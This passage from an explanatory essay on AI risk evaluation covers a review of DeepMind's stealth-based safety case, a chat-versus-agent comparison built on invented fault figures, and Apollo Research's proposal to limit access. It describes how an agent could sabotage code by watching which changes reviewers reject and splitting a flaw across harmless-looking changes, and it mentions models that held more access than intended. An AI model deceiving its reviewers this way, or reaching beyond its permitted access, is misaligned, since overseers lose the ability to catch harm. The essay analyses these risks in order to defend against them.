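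The reviewers defined severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Knight Capital lost less than half that sum, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both cases were accidents, whereas someone who intends harm has to hide that intent as well as get the code approved, and may need several attempts. But checks that miss an honest mistake could also miss sabotage that looks like one. If one bad change is enough, a model might need to escape notice only once, which requires much less stealth than a long campaign.

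DeepMind's argument also relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this claim, in which DeepMind said that such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They considered this an intuitive analogy, not evidence. The analogy is even weaker if an AI system works faster than its human colleagues and runs as many copies at once.

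Even a sound safety case goes out of date. If a model stays below DeepMind's alert level, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the threshold too. If the rounds were six months apart, time horizons would more than triple between them at METR's current doubling time. The reviewers add that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make products more useful, so DeepMind is trying to develop some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe.

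DeepMind had only a small part in the review. It clarified the intent of its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. A defender of the safety case could reasonably reply that the case covers only deliberate, covert harm, and that a company needs other rules for accidents. This would answer much of the objection about CrowdStrike, but it would still leave unclear which system, with what memory and permissions, the argument applies to.

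### The same model in a chat window and as an agent

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much the setting can matter. OpenAI tested whether the model would produce forbidden content in conversations, but said it did not believe these tests reflected real-world risk. The model was meant for programming, and OpenAI did not intend to offer it as a general chatbot. OpenAI also rated it below High on AI self-improvement, a rating of the model itself that is the same whether it answers questions or runs overnight.

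Suppose a software company uses such a model in a chat window. An engineer asks it for code five times a day and copies the answers into the company's program, or 1,250 pieces of code in a year of 250 working days. Another company runs the model as an agent that keeps notes from day to day and has permission to change the code directly. It makes 40 changes a day, or 10,000 a year.

Suppose also that one piece of code in 10,000 contains a fault that could cause a disaster like CrowdStrike's. The engineer who copies the code notices half of these faults, and the company's ordinary review catches 95% of the rest. The figures are invented, and the fault rate is probably far too high, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact rate.

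| How the company uses the model | Pieces of code a year | Dangerous faults caught | Chance that at least one gets through in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window, with ordinary review | 1,250 | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Agent, with ordinary review | 10,000 | 95% | 5% |
| Agent, without review | 10,000 | None | 63% |

The unreviewed agent is about 200 times as likely to cause a disaster as the model in the chat window, although the two have the same ability. The agent writes eight times as much code, and without any checks, all of its dangerous faults get through instead of one in 40.

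For accidents like these, a threshold on ability could even lead evaluators to treat the safer model as the more dangerous one, because a more capable model should make fewer mistakes in the same job. The more capable model becomes more dangerous if the company is so impressed that it stops reviewing the code.

Deliberate sabotage requires different abilities in the two settings. In the chat window, the model has to persuade the engineer to copy a flaw, and if it has no memory, it gets no information about what happened next. The agent doesn't have to persuade anyone to copy the code. It can see which changes the reviewers reject, record the reasons, and split a flaw among several changes that each look harmless. It still needs to plan well and deceive any reviewers. A persuasion test would therefore be more relevant to the chatbot, and a long-term planning test to the agent.

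### Apollo Research's proposal to limit access first

Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a way to act without first agreeing on a dangerous level of ability. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, they recommend limiting three things outside the model: its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances and its permissions. They intend these limits to supplement work on abilities and alignment, and say organisations can start applying them today.

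They worry that society will otherwise drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have the means to cause a loss of control, or could get them, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Limiting access helps in both cases, so people can decide that a model shouldn't run a power station without first settling whether it has secret aims.

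In the example above, the second company could let its agent propose changes but require a person to approve them. If the reviewers were as good as assumed, this would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 63% to 5%. The company would not need to know the model's time horizon or its score on any test of stealth.

Permissions are also easier to measure than ability. An administrator can list what an agent may read, change and spend, whereas estimates of time horizons have very wide ranges. However, the list shows only the access people meant to give, and the models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests had more than that. More capable systems may be able to get more access beyond the list, so an organisation that limits permissions still needs some idea of the system's ability.

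Limits on access also make a system less useful. If an agent makes 40 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of an engineer's working day. If each change would have taken an engineer half an hour to make, the agent saves 20 hours of work before review and about 13 after it. A competitor that skips the review saves the full 20 hours, as long as nothing goes wrong.

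Safeguards are hard to maintain even when a company considers them important and the software works. In May 2025, Anthropic began using automatic filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months later. These filters limit what a model will answer, not what it can access, but access permissions could also fail to cover one group of users.

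The proposal also requires judgments about which uses are too risky. Most people would agree that uses involving a power grid or nuclear weapons are. Research inside an AI company is harder to judge, because an agent with broad access could do some of the worst damage there, but restrictions would also burden the company most. People who think that only a superintelligence is dangerous would probably accept fewer restrictions on this research than people who worry about moderately capable saboteurs.

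Limits on access work only if whoever runs the system applies them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can give the model a memory, an internet connection and a bank password, and the developer can't take them away. Deciding whether to publish is the developer's last chance to limit the danger, and it requires estimating what the model could do with the most time and access anyone is likely to give it.
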